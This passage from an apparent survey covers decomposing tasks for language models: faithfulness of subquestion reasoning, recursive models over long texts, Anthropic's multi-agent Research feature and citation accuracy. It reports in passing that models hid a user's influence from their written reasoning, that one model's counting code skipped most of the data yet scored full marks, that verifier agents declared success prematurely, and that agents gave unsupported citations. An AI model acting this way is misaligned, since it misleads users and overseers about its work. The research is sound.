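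Nobody can observe a model's real reasoning directly, so the researchers used indirect tests. First they cut the reasoning short at each step and asked for an answer. If the model gives its final answer after one step out of five, the other four probably had little effect on it. The truncation score is the area between a line at 100% and the curve showing the percentage of early answers that match the final one. A score of 10.8 means that, averaged over all the cuts, about 89% of the early answers matched.

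They also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning steps. A separate call to the model added an error to a random step, the model rewrote the steps after it, and the researchers recorded whether the answer changed. For example, one question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, and the steps correctly gave 1996 and 2004. If 1996 is changed to 2006, a model that relies on its steps should change its answer.

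Finally, they had the user suggest a wrong answer while asking for the model's opinion. Many answers followed the suggestion, but the researchers never found it mentioned in the written reasoning. A drop in accuracy therefore indicates that something outside the written reasoning affected the answer.

| Measure | Direct answer after examples | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
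|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary questions | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score (higher is more faithful) | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 63.1% | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

Isolation lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points compared with chain of thought, or about 50 more wrong answers in 1,200. It kept only a third of chain of thought's gain over answering directly. On the science questions it scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% for answering with no written reasoning. But when the user suggested a wrong answer, the isolated version did best, 7.9 points ahead of chain of thought. Whether isolation is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often prompts contain misleading material.

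Some of the lost accuracy probably came from poorly phrased subquestions. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and then repeated it instead of correcting it. A model that relies on its steps also tends to carry a mistake in one of them into its final answer, which it could still get right if it ignored that step.

Most of the sensitivity to inserted mistakes appeared once the model wrote subquestions, even when it answered them in one context. But this format made the model more susceptible to the user's suggestion than ordinary chain of thought did, even though a list of subquestions can look more trustworthy than a paragraph of reasoning. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 29.1 points when the model answered subquestions in one context, 21.3 when it used ordinary chain of thought, and 9.2 when it answered subquestions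 in separate contexts.

Separate contexts did not remove the influence entirely, because the model still sees the suggestion when it writes the subquestions and when it combines the answers. It can write leading subquestions or disregard subanswers that contradict the suggestion. In another test, the researchers made "A" the correct choice in every worked example to test whether this would bias the model towards "A". The three methods were about equally robust to this bias, so isolation is not an advantage against every kind of bias.

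The results are good evidence that isolation changed what this model relied on, since isolation did better on all three main tests. They are weaker evidence about harder tasks, because the model could answer 72.8% of the questions without examples or written reasoning, so many of the steps may have been unnecessary. The study did not have people check the steps, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues left it to later work to test whether more faithful reasoning would help anyone detect undesirable behaviour.

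These measurements come from one 2023 model. Developers now train reasoning models to work through long chains of thought before they answer. Such a model might depend more on its steps because harder problems require them, or it might handle isolated subquestions better and lose less accuracy. The 4.2-point loss in accuracy and the gains in faithfulness may therefore not apply to reasoning models.

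### Elicit after Ought

Ought did not continue the research programme for long. In 2022, a commenter suggested that it put less effort into making a commercially successful product. Ought replied that, as a non-profit, it did not have to make one. In September 2023 it sold its intellectual property to Elicit, now an independent public benefit corporation, and most of its staff moved there. Paul Christiano was one of the three board members who approved the sale. Ought (2023) expected its operations to be "minimal for the next few years", though it might resume work if Elicit returned profits.

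The move seems to have worked commercially. About 1,500 people used Elicit each month at the time of Ought's 2022 plan. By the spin-off, Elicit reported over 200,000 users and $9 million in seed funding. It raised another $22 million in 2025, and by October 2026 it said that more than 5 million researchers trusted it.

Elicit still shows users many of the steps that Ought wanted people to be able to check. This is clearest in its systematic reviews, which collect and assess the studies on a question by a set procedure. Elicit proposes criteria for including papers, and the user can edit them, switch them off or add others. It then applies each criterion to each paper. According to Elicit's help pages, users can see every decision with a supporting quotation and overrule it. They can also see which criterion an excluded paper failed first. When Elicit extracts data from the remaining papers,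 it gives quotations and an explanation for each answer.

These subquestions are part of a working product, and a reviewer can decide in a minute whether, for example, a quotation shows that a trial included adults. A correction changes which papers enter the review. Using human judgement to correct one review is more modest than using it to train the system, but unlike Ought's developers, the reviewer does not need to know the right answer to the whole question beforehand.

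Newer features let the model do more of the splitting. In December 2025, Elicit (2025) introduced a Research Agent, which turns a user's request into a "systematic program" and runs it. Users can watch the agent work and ask for changes afterwards. For the full launch in August 2026, Elicit promised that users could follow the agent's reasoning in real time and inspect every claim through sentence-level citations.

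The launch also included a benchmark that scores the reasoning behind drug development decisions, because Elicit thought most existing benchmarks tested narrow tasks or only final answers. The agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting. Elicit designed the test, so the comparison needs independent confirmation, but the choice to score reasoning is close to Ought's original argument.

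People can still specify the process. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) describes Skills, which let researchers write down a way of working and share it with colleagues. Other features require less work from the user. A month later, *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) announced Routines, with which the agent can search for new evidence every week, decide what matters, update a document and present a summary for review. A busy user may check only the summary, even though the citations are one click away.

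Outside evaluations suggest that such checking is still necessary. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects research on these tools, reports that Elicit's accuracy at extracting data is imperfect and varies with the type of information. In comparisons with completed reviews, a larger share of what Elicit found was relevant, but it missed more of the relevant studies, and repeated searches gave different results. Users can find unsupported sentences in a report by checking its citations, but this doesn't reveal studies that the search missed.

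## Map-reduce and recursive calls over long documents

The method that helped Ought's placebo program most was to ask one question about every paragraph of a paper and then combine the answers. Programmers call this pattern map-reduce. The map step applies the same operation to every piece of the input, and the reduce step merges the results. The pattern comes from distributed computing, where it can be used to count how often each word occurs on a billion web pages. Each machine counts the words on its own pages, and a second round of machines adds up the counts. Splitting the work this way doesn't reduce accuracy, because the count for one page doesn't depend on any other page.

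Long documents rarely divide cleanly into independent chunks. In *LLM×MapReduce*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) trace the use of map-reduce with language models to the software library LangChain, which introduced it in 2022. They found that plain map-reduce did poorly on newer tests of long texts, and they blamed two problems. One is dependency between chunks. Page 10 of a report may name the treasurer while page 200 records only that the treasurer signed a contract, so neither page alone shows who signed. The other is conflict between chunks, as when a draft budget in one and the final budget in another support different answers.

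Their own version has three stages, each of which prompts an existing model without further training:

1. **Map.** The model reads each chunk xᵢ together with the user's question Q and writes a result, sᵢ = f_map(xᵢ, Q).
2. **Collapse.** If the results are too long to fit in the context window together, the program sorts them into groups and the model compresses each group. This repeats until everything fits.
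3. **Reduce.** The model answers the question from what remains, a = f_reduce(c₁ … c_K, Q).

The new part is the form of each result, which contains the relevant facts from the chunk, the model's reasoning, an answer, and a confidence score out of 5. The facts and reasoning help with dependencies, since the reduce step can combine two facts that do not answer the question separately. The confidence scores help with conflicts. To keep the scores comparable across independent calls, every prompt contains the same worked examples. In one, the text states that Jerry is 18, can swim, and wants to be an athlete. The claim that Jerry can swim gets 5 points, the claim that he will become an athlete gets 3.5, and the claim that he can play chess gets 0.

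On InfiniteBench, a set of tasks whose inputs average over 100,000 tokens, Llama 3 with an 8,000-token window scored 68.7 with this method, while GPT-4 scored 57.3 without it. When Zhou and colleagues removed both the structured results and the shared confidence examples, the average on English-language tasks fell by 15.3 points to 25.9, while simple retrieval barely changed. Most of the benefit therefore came from the information passed on from each chunk. If the leaf summary from *Pride and Prejudice* in OpenAI's book summariser had also included the words "her hand" and a middling confidence score, the next step might have connected those words with the dance instead of accepting that there was a marriage proposal.

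### Why longer windows did not end the practice

These texts had to be split for Llama 3 because its context window was small. By 2024, some models accepted a million tokens, so developers could often fit an entire document in the prompt. Many still split documents because models tend to answer less accurately as the prompt grows, even well below the limit, a decline known as context rot.

*Context Rot* (2025), by the retrieval company Chroma, isolates the effect of length better than most tests, in which longer inputs also make the task harder. Chroma asked 18 models questions that could each be answered from a single sentence, and varied only the amount of text around that sentence. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, which was to write every week. The models did well on short texts and became less reliable as the text grew.

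Accuracy fell faster when the answer was less similar in meaning to the question. It also fell when Chroma added sentences that nearly answered the question, such as one about advice from a college professor. Chroma works on retrieval, so it has an interest in showing that long prompts are unreliable, but it published its code, and the design is sound.

The decline is steeper when the answer depends on nearly every line. In the synthetic half of the benchmark *Oolong* (2025), a model has to classify each entry and then answer questions about the totals. GPT-5 scored 85.6 on inputs of 8,000 tokens and 46.4 on inputs of 128,000, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.9 to 62.4. Nearly all the models tested could accept at least 200,000 tokens, so the inputs fit within their limits. Part of the drop reflects extra work rather than context rot, because a longer list offers more chances to miscount.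 These models are from 2025, and the scores of current ones may fall less.

Splitting replaces one source of error with others. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate them by writing the share of the ideal score that a split system keeps as a product:

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_aggregator × ρ_model

The first factor is the best score achievable from perfect notes on the separate chunks, as a fraction of the ideal score. It is low when the answer depends on connections that the notes cannot capture. The second is the fraction of that best score that the actual merging model reaches with perfect notes. The third is the fraction of the model's score that remains when real, flawed notes replace the perfect ones. With values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system keeps about 68% of the ideal score.

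Short chunks should keep the third factor high, but a single pass avoids the losses in the first two. Xu and colleagues prove that splitting a text works better beyond some length if a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with length and the split system's loss per chunk stays bounded. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so their experiments matter more than the proof.

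The researchers tested five models from 2024 on six kinds of task, with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Splitting the input generally helped with finding a particular number, answering questions and summarising, but made little difference to looking up a value in a list. It failed when the model had to work out the hidden name of a character in a script, because the clues were spread through the dialogue and only made sense together.

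Even a simple task can go wrong if the program passes the user's question unchanged to the worker reading each chunk. Suppose one chunk contains 3, 5 and 9, another contains 4, 8 and 12, and the user wants the second smallest number overall, which is 4. If each worker returns the second smallest number in its own chunk, the merging step receives 5 and 8 but not 4. Each worker has to return its two smallest numbers instead. Xu and colleagues had a separate planning model rewrite the instructions in this way, and the results improved.

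### A prompt stored as a variable

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025, revised 2026) lets the model decide more of how a long text is split. It describes most earlier methods for long texts as task-specific and cites Wu and colleagues' book summariser as an example. This description is accurate about how the summariser handled books, but it doesn't mention the labellers.

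A recursive language model takes a prompt and returns a response, like an ordinary one. Inside, it works as follows:

1. The program opens a Python session and stores the user's entire prompt there as a variable. It also provides a function that sends text to a model and returns the reply.
2. The main model, called the root, receives a short description of the variable, with its length, its opening and instructions for reading parts of it.
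3. The root writes code. The code can search the text, cut it into slices, or call a model on each slice in a loop and store the replies in new variables.
4. The session runs the code. The root receives only short metadata about anything the code printed, such as its length and first few lines.
5. The root writes more code until it sets the variable reserved for the final answer, and the program returns the contents of that variable.

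The long text stays out of the root's context window unless the root prints some of it. If each round adds 2,000 tokens to the root's history, GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens allows 136 rounds, and the code in each round can start any number of calls. The answer can also be longer than a model could write in one call, because code assembles it from stored pieces.

An orchestrator like the one in the bus example has to write out every subagent's task. This is practical for four documents but not for 3,000 lines, which a loop of a few lines of code can cover. Zhang and colleagues consider the use of such loops perhaps the most important difference from earlier systems in which models call other models.

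They also varied the recursion depth. At depth 0 the root can write code but cannot call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models. At greater depths, the models it calls can also open Python sessions and call other models.

### What GPT-5 gained

The main experiments used GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the recursive calls. CodeQA asks about large collections of program code, and BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers are spread across several documents out of 1,000. OOLONG is a 50-question part of the counting benchmark. Zhang and colleagues made OOLONG-Pairs from the same data. It asks for every pair of users who meet some condition, such as both having asked a question about a place. Each cell gives the score and the average cost per question.

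| Test | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 (no cost given) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 92.0 ($0.51) |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

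GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents did not fit in its context window, and some CodeQA inputs were also too long. On both tests, most of the gain was already present at depth 0, where the root model could not call another model. OpenCode, a coding agent, scored slightly higher than the depth-1 system on both tests once it had the text as a file, with 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus and 64.0 on CodeQA. So the gain on these tests came mainly from keeping the text outside the window and searching it with code.

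OOLONG is better evidence for splitting. Code alone lowered GPT-5's score from 44.0 to 36.0, probably because keyword searches can't reliably separate questions that ask for a person from those that ask for a place. Adding calls to GPT-5-mini for the labelling raised the score to 56.0. The average cost tripled, mostly because of a few very long runs, but across the experiments the median recursive run was cheaper than the median run of the base model. With 50 test questions, the 12-point gain over the base model equals six more right answers, and the further gain at depth 3 equals one.

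The most dramatic result is on OOLONG-Pairs, where GPT-5 alone had an F1 score near zero although the text took up only about an eighth of its context window. F1 rewards a list for including the right pairs and leaving out wrong ones. A thousand entries make 499,500 possible pairs, and one system listed 10,731. GPT-5 alone has to keep track of the pairs and write them out one by one. In the recursive system, models only need to label the entries, and ordinary code then finds the pairs with two nested loops. The test still shows a real advantage, though it has only 20 questions and is unusually well suited to a system that can write programs.

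### When more calls made things worse

Qwen3-Coder, an open model that Zhang and colleagues tested in the same way, did better on CodeQA without calling other models. It scored 66.0 at depth 0, 56.0 at depth 1 and 44.0 at depth 3, while the average cost rose from $0.18 at depth 0 to $0.92 at depth 1. On OOLONG, its score rose from 36.0 to 48.0 with one level of calls but fell to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor programming, because Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and at greater depths the models it called made them too. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, its score rose from 44.7 to 68.0 at depth 2.

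*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, March 2026), an independent reproduction, found more harm. It tested two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on OOLONG and a simple search for one fact in a long text.

| Model and test | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, finding one fact | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, finding one fact | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
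| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Finding one fact took DeepSeek 3.6 seconds alone and 344.5 seconds at recursion depth 2. In one depth-2 run, the system answered a question about "magic numbers" hidden in the text with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the numbers of protons or neutrons that make atomic nuclei especially stable, but the list was not in the text.

The study is small, with a single run of 20 questions per condition, so DeepSeek's fall from 85% to 70% is a difference of three answers. DeepSeek's 0% on OOLONG is also misleading, because Wang found that it had worked out the answers but written long explanations instead of the short form the scoring required. Its rise to 42.1 is therefore weak evidence of better performance on long texts. Kimi K2's losses are harder to dismiss, though they too include formatting mistakes, such as returning a line of Python instead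 of the number it would print. Wang's OOLONG inputs were at most about 65,000 tokens, half the length Zhang and colleagues used. Kimi K2 could handle these well by itself, and the recursive setup mostly gave it more ways to fail.

The case for greater depth is stronger in theory. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion to a fixed depth gives no more computational power than one model that keeps summarising its own context, while unlimited depth gives exponentially more. But the proof concerns what such systems could compute in principle. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a GPT-5 system that summarised its context as it filled scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, while recursion at depth 1 scored 58.0. At present, a model's reliability at each step seems to matter more than what the structure would allow a perfect model to do.

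### Who checks a loop

In a recursive language model, the root model decides how to split the input as it works. The developers influence that choice through the prompt, which includes sample programs for dividing a book or a set of documents. Without an extra warning in the prompt, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for basic tasks.

On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with the recursive system, and 65.6% when researchers also told the recursive system how to split the problems. Their instructions were to copy each subproblem word for word into a self-contained question and to check each answer before another step used it. Similar advice lowered GPT-5.2's score to 28.6% when it worked alone, so the instructions helped only when it could pass the subproblems to separate calls. These self-contained questions are close to the checkable subquestions that alignment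 researchers wanted, except that other model calls did the checking.

A person could judge many of the pieces too. In one BrowseComp-Plus run, which cost 8 cents, GPT-5 had to find the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. Its code searched 1,000 documents for the names of likely dishes and for words such as "festival", then sent a promising passage to another model, which found the winner's name. A reader who knows Python can see which words the code searched for, and so which documents no model read, and can check the important passage in a few minutes.

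Runs on OOLONG are much harder to follow. A single call may only classify "What does IOC stand for?" as a question about an abbreviation or a place, which anyone can check in seconds. But Qwen3-Coder made about 500 calls on average in its correct runs, and sometimes sent every line to a model separately. At ten seconds a label, checking 3,182 questions would take almost nine hours. Checking a random sample of 100 would take about 17 minutes and give a fair estimate of the error rate, because the loop does the same thing to every line. Nobody in these experiments used such a sample to correct a run.

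A checker would also have to read the code around the calls. In one task, the model had to determine, without estimating, whether more of 3,182 questions asked for a description than for a number. The counting code that Zhang and colleagues reproduce from Qwen3-Coder's run stops after the first 1,000 questions. The answer was still correct, so a score based on the answer gives full marks despite the shortcut, which is easy to see in the loop.

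In another run, Qwen3-Coder labelled the entries, built a list of pairs and stored it in a variable. It then started over five times and returned a different, incorrect answer. The stored list was apparently correct, so the failure was in the last step, and someone reading the trace could have recovered the answer without redoing the labelling.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to act as a root. They collected 2,250 runs by the much larger Qwen3-Coder, discarded those that scored zero or finished in one round, and trained the small model on the rounds of the remaining 1,072. Its scores on the four tests rose by a median of 28%. They focused on the root because they thought answering a sub-call required little more than general ability, whereas managing the code and the calls had to be learned.

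OpenAI had done the reverse with its book summariser, training the model on the pieces and keeping the method of splitting the book fixed. The new training is closer to how H′ is trained in iterated amplification, except that the small model imitated a larger model instead of a person, and the final score decided which runs it learned from. This filter could keep a run that reached the right total through a careless count and discard one that labelled every line correctly but scored zero because it returned the wrong variable.

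## Retrieval pipelines and Anthropic's Research feature

The programs in the experiments above received all their text from the user. A research assistant has to find its text on the web or in a company's files, and what it should search for next often depends on what earlier searches returned.

### From one search to many

The basic method for answering from found text is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). In a typical version, a program cuts a collection of documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program turns the user's question into a list of the same kind and compares it with each chunk, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

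similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The chunks with the highest similarity go into the model's prompt, and the model answers from them. Ought's baseline for reading papers was very similar but kept only the top-ranked paragraph.

Anthropic calls this static retrieval, because the program fetches one set of chunks and the model can't request more. It works well when the passage containing the answer resembles the question. But if someone asks who was president of the United States when scientists discovered superconductivity, a search on the whole question may return only articles about physics, because few pages mention both the president and the discovery.

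*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed Self-Ask, a prompting method that splits such questions as the model answers them. The model first writes a query for the year of the discovery. A search engine returns 1911, which the model needs before it can write the next query, asking who was president that year.

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) describes GraphRAG, a method for answering questions that no single passage can answer, such as what the main themes of a whole collection are. In advance, a language model lists the people, places and other things in each chunk of text and how they are related. An algorithm groups the closely connected ones, and the model summarises each group. To answer a question, the model drafts partial answers from these summaries, rates how helpful each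 draft is, and merges the best ones. This is map-reduce with the material sorted by subject instead of page order. The groups depend only on the documents, so they stay the same whatever the user asks.

Research, a feature of Anthropic's assistant Claude, works more like Self-Ask, except that several agents search at once. Anthropic says it chose this approach because developers can't plan the steps of an open-ended inquiry in advance, since each finding may change what is worth looking for.

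### How Research splits a question

Anthropic's account of June 2025 describes a run as follows:

1. The lead agent thinks through the question and saves its plan outside its context window. The system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens, and the plan could otherwise disappear.
2. It starts subagents, usually three to five at a time. Each receives an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task.
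3. Each subagent searches, judges the results, looks for gaps and writes its next query, often using several tools at once. It then returns its findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. If so, it changes its plan or starts more subagents.
5. When the lead agent has enough, the system passes the report and the documents to a separate citation agent, which finds the places where citations belong.

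A subagent can change direction after every result, but the lead agent waits for a whole batch of subagents to finish, so it can't redirect one whose search is unproductive. A single slow subagent also delays the whole process.

Anthropic shaped this behaviour mainly through prompts, whereas the developers of Kimi's agent swarm later trained the orchestrator itself. Willison (2025) quotes some of the prompts in a blog post titled *Anthropic*. In one, Anthropic instructs the lead agent to leave long searches to subagents and, unless the query is straightforward, to start by running subagents in parallel, typically three.

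The developers wrote many of the instructions in response to early failures. The first lead agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. They also gave subagents vague tasks, such as researching the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then explored the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The later prompts recommend roughly one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. The model still chooses how to split the task.

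Anthropic's example of a task that suits this design is naming all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searched for them one after another and failed, but the multi-agent system divided the work among subagents and found the correct answers.

Apple's board has almost no bearing on who sits on Microsoft's, so the subagents don't need to communicate with each other. Each can return a short list of names, and the lead agent only has to combine them. The answer to each subquestion is also easy to check, because anyone can compare the names with the company's website in a minute or two. A question about why chip prices rose would suit this approach much less well, because the lead agent would have to weigh the findings against each other.

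### Splitting or spending

In Anthropic's internal test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This is a relative improvement, so if Opus 4 alone had scored 40 out of 100, the multi-agent system would have scored about 76. Anthropic did not publish either score, the number of questions, or the number of tokens each side used. It said that multi-agent systems do especially well on questions that branch into independent searches, so the gain on other questions may be smaller.

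Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web. The number of tokens used, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95% of the variance in performance, and token use alone explained 80%. Anthropic concluded that the main advantage of multi-agent systems is that they can put as many tokens into a problem as it needs.

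In Anthropic's data, an agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. The multi-agent system in the 90.2% comparison therefore probably used many more tokens than the single agent. It may have done better because the question was divided into parts, or because it did several times as much searching. Only a comparison with equal token budgets could distinguish between these explanations.

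The 80% figure is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a single agent would have done as well with the extra tokens, or that it could have used them at all. A single agent's 200,000-token context window filled up long before a team's combined windows did. On this reading, splitting the work helped because it let the system use more tokens. That was a real benefit in 2025, but any other way around the context limit would provide it too.

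Anthropic also found that performance improved more from upgrading Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than from doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

### Anthropic's later accounts

By early 2026, a single agent could work for much longer because context compaction kept its context window from filling up. Compaction shortens the record of the agent's earlier work whenever it reaches a set length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a single agent's accuracy on BrowseComp improved meaningfully as its limit rose from 1 million tokens to 10 million. Most runs never used the full limit, so the increase mattered for the very hard questions. It made no difference to the older Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that a model must be capable enough to benefit from a longer search.

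Anthropic also tested a multi-agent system. Its orchestrator had no search tools and could only start subagents, each with a context window of 200,000 tokens. The system scored 86.8%, 2.8 points more than the best single agent. On DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 tasks that mostly require exhaustive lists, it scored 92.5% and the best single agent scored 91.3%. Both leads were small, although a multi-agent system should have a clear advantage in these kinds of searches.

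The results are not directly comparable with the previous year's 90.2%. The tests and models differ, scores around 90% leave little room for improvement, and each DeepSearchQA result comes from a single run. The budgets were also unequal again. On DeepSearchQA, the orchestrator and each subagent could use up to 3 million tokens, while the single agent could use up to 10 million in total. Even so, the most likely interpretation is that much of the original advantage came from getting around the limits of one context window, and that compaction now provides much of the same benefit.

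Anthropic's advice to developers has also become more cautious. In January 2026, *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* put their token use at 3 to 10 times that of a single agent on equivalent tasks. It described teams that spent months building elaborate systems, then found that better prompts for one agent worked equally well. By April, in *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), Anthropic recommended starting with the simplest pattern that could work, because it had seen teams choose designs that appealed to them for sounding sophisticated.

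In 2025 Anthropic said that running subagents and tools in parallel had cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, compared with its own early agents, which searched one step at a time. In 2026, however, it said that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more work, and that their main benefit is thoroughness. It gave research on market trends in Asia and in Europe as an example of work that splits well, because neither part depends on the other's findings.

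### Who checks the work

A research report rarely has one correct answer that a program could look for. Anthropic therefore had a language model grade the reports during development, starting with about 20 queries that represented real use. The grader's rubric had five criteria:

- whether the claims match the sources
- whether the cited sources match the claims
- whether the report covers everything the user asked for
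- whether it relies on primary sources in preference to weaker secondary ones
- whether the agents used the right tools a reasonable number of times

Anthropic tried using several graders for the different components, but one model call with one prompt was the most consistent and agreed best with human judgement. It returned scores between 0 and 1 and a pass or fail. Apart from tool use, it graded only the finished report. No criterion measured whether the lead agent split the question sensibly or whether a particular subagent's findings were right.

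Human testers also found a problem that the automated grading had missed. Early agents consistently chose content farms, websites that produce cheap articles designed to rank highly in search engines, over authoritative sources such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. The developers added guidance on source quality to the prompts, which helped. A citation check would have been unlikely to catch this problem, because an article from a content farm can support the claim it is cited for and still be an unreliable source.

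When users complained that agents missed obvious information, the developers couldn't at first tell whether the queries were bad, the sources were poor or a tool had broken. Full tracing let them diagnose such failures and fix them systematically. Anthropic also monitors the agents' patterns of decisions, but to protect privacy it doesn't look at the contents of individual conversations, so this monitoring can't reveal whether a subagent misread a document. In ordinary use, only the lead agent and the user could notice that kind of error.

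Developers used people's judgements to correct Research by changing its prompts. Those judgements were mostly about reports and recurring failures, and seldom about the answer to a single subquestion. This was a sensible use of the developers' time, since a fault that appears in thousands of runs deserves more attention than one wrong answer. However, each piece of the work received much less supervision than OpenAI's labellers gave the book summariser.

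Anthropic recommends giving some checks, such as confirming claims and citations, to a separate verification subagent, because a verifier needs little context about how the work was done. The most significant failure of these subagents is declaring success after one or two tests pass. Anthropic's remedy is to require complete checks in the prompt, but the developer still has to find out whether the verifier ran them.

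### Whether citations make a report checkable

The user mainly sees the finished report, and the citations make it possible to check that report. Checking a citation means answering a small question, whether the source supports the statement, and a person can do that without redoing the research. In that sense, citations provide checkable subquestions even when the orchestrator split the work differently.

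In Research, the citation agent looks for sources only after the lead agent has written the text, so a citation shows where a reader can find support for a claim, but not necessarily where the claim came from. That may be enough for a reader who only wants to check whether a statement is true. But if the lead agent has written something that no document supports, the citation agent must either leave it uncited or attach a source that merely resembles it. Anthropic wrote that this stage "ensures all claims are properly attributed to their sources", but it gave no measurements.

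Researchers have measured citations in other systems, in several ways. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a framework for auditing such reports, separates two of them. Let C be 1 when a statement cites a source and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 when the source actually supports the statement. Summing over every pair of statement and source gives:

citation accuracy = Σ(C × F) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × F) / ΣF

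In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. A source supports a statement in ten pairs, so thoroughness is 4/10. A report that cites one obvious fact correctly and nothing else would have perfect accuracy but very low thoroughness.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models as research agents with web search. For the 11 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked, and 81% to 96% led to a page on the right topic. But the sources supported the specific claims only 39% to 77% of the time. With GPT-5.4, nearly every link worked and 93.7% of the pages were relevant, but only 47.7% of the claims passed the fact check. A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages could easily trust the claims too much.

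They also varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 150. The share of claims that passed the fact check fell steeply:

| Tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The shares of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues think models confuse facts from different sources as the number of sources grows. If they are right, giving each subagent a few sources of its own might help, but they did not test this.

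The absolute figures may be too pessimistic. A language model checked the claims, after the researchers had calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements. It failed any claim it was uncertain about. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which the writer may not have intended. But these rules were the same at every search depth, so they don't obviously explain the decline. Newer models may be more careful, but that isn't guaranteed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that it is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinates factual claims slightly more.

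Pass-or-fail grading also hides the many cases in which a source only partly supports a claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real sources in three models' answers to biomedical research questions. The source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and did not support it in 15.9%. Partial support is probably the hardest error for a busy reader to notice. For example, the cited paper may be about the right drug and even contain the right number, but for a different group of patients.

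*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) looks at one such overstatement, the claim that an existing paper nearly matches a new research question. When the researchers supplied the papers, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims. The systems' own checks rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model can often catch its own exaggeration when it judges one claim against one paper.

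### Where citations go wrong in a team of agents

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies the systems most like Research. In these three open-source systems, searchers compress web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Citation recall here is the share of statements needing a citation that their cited sources support.

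| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

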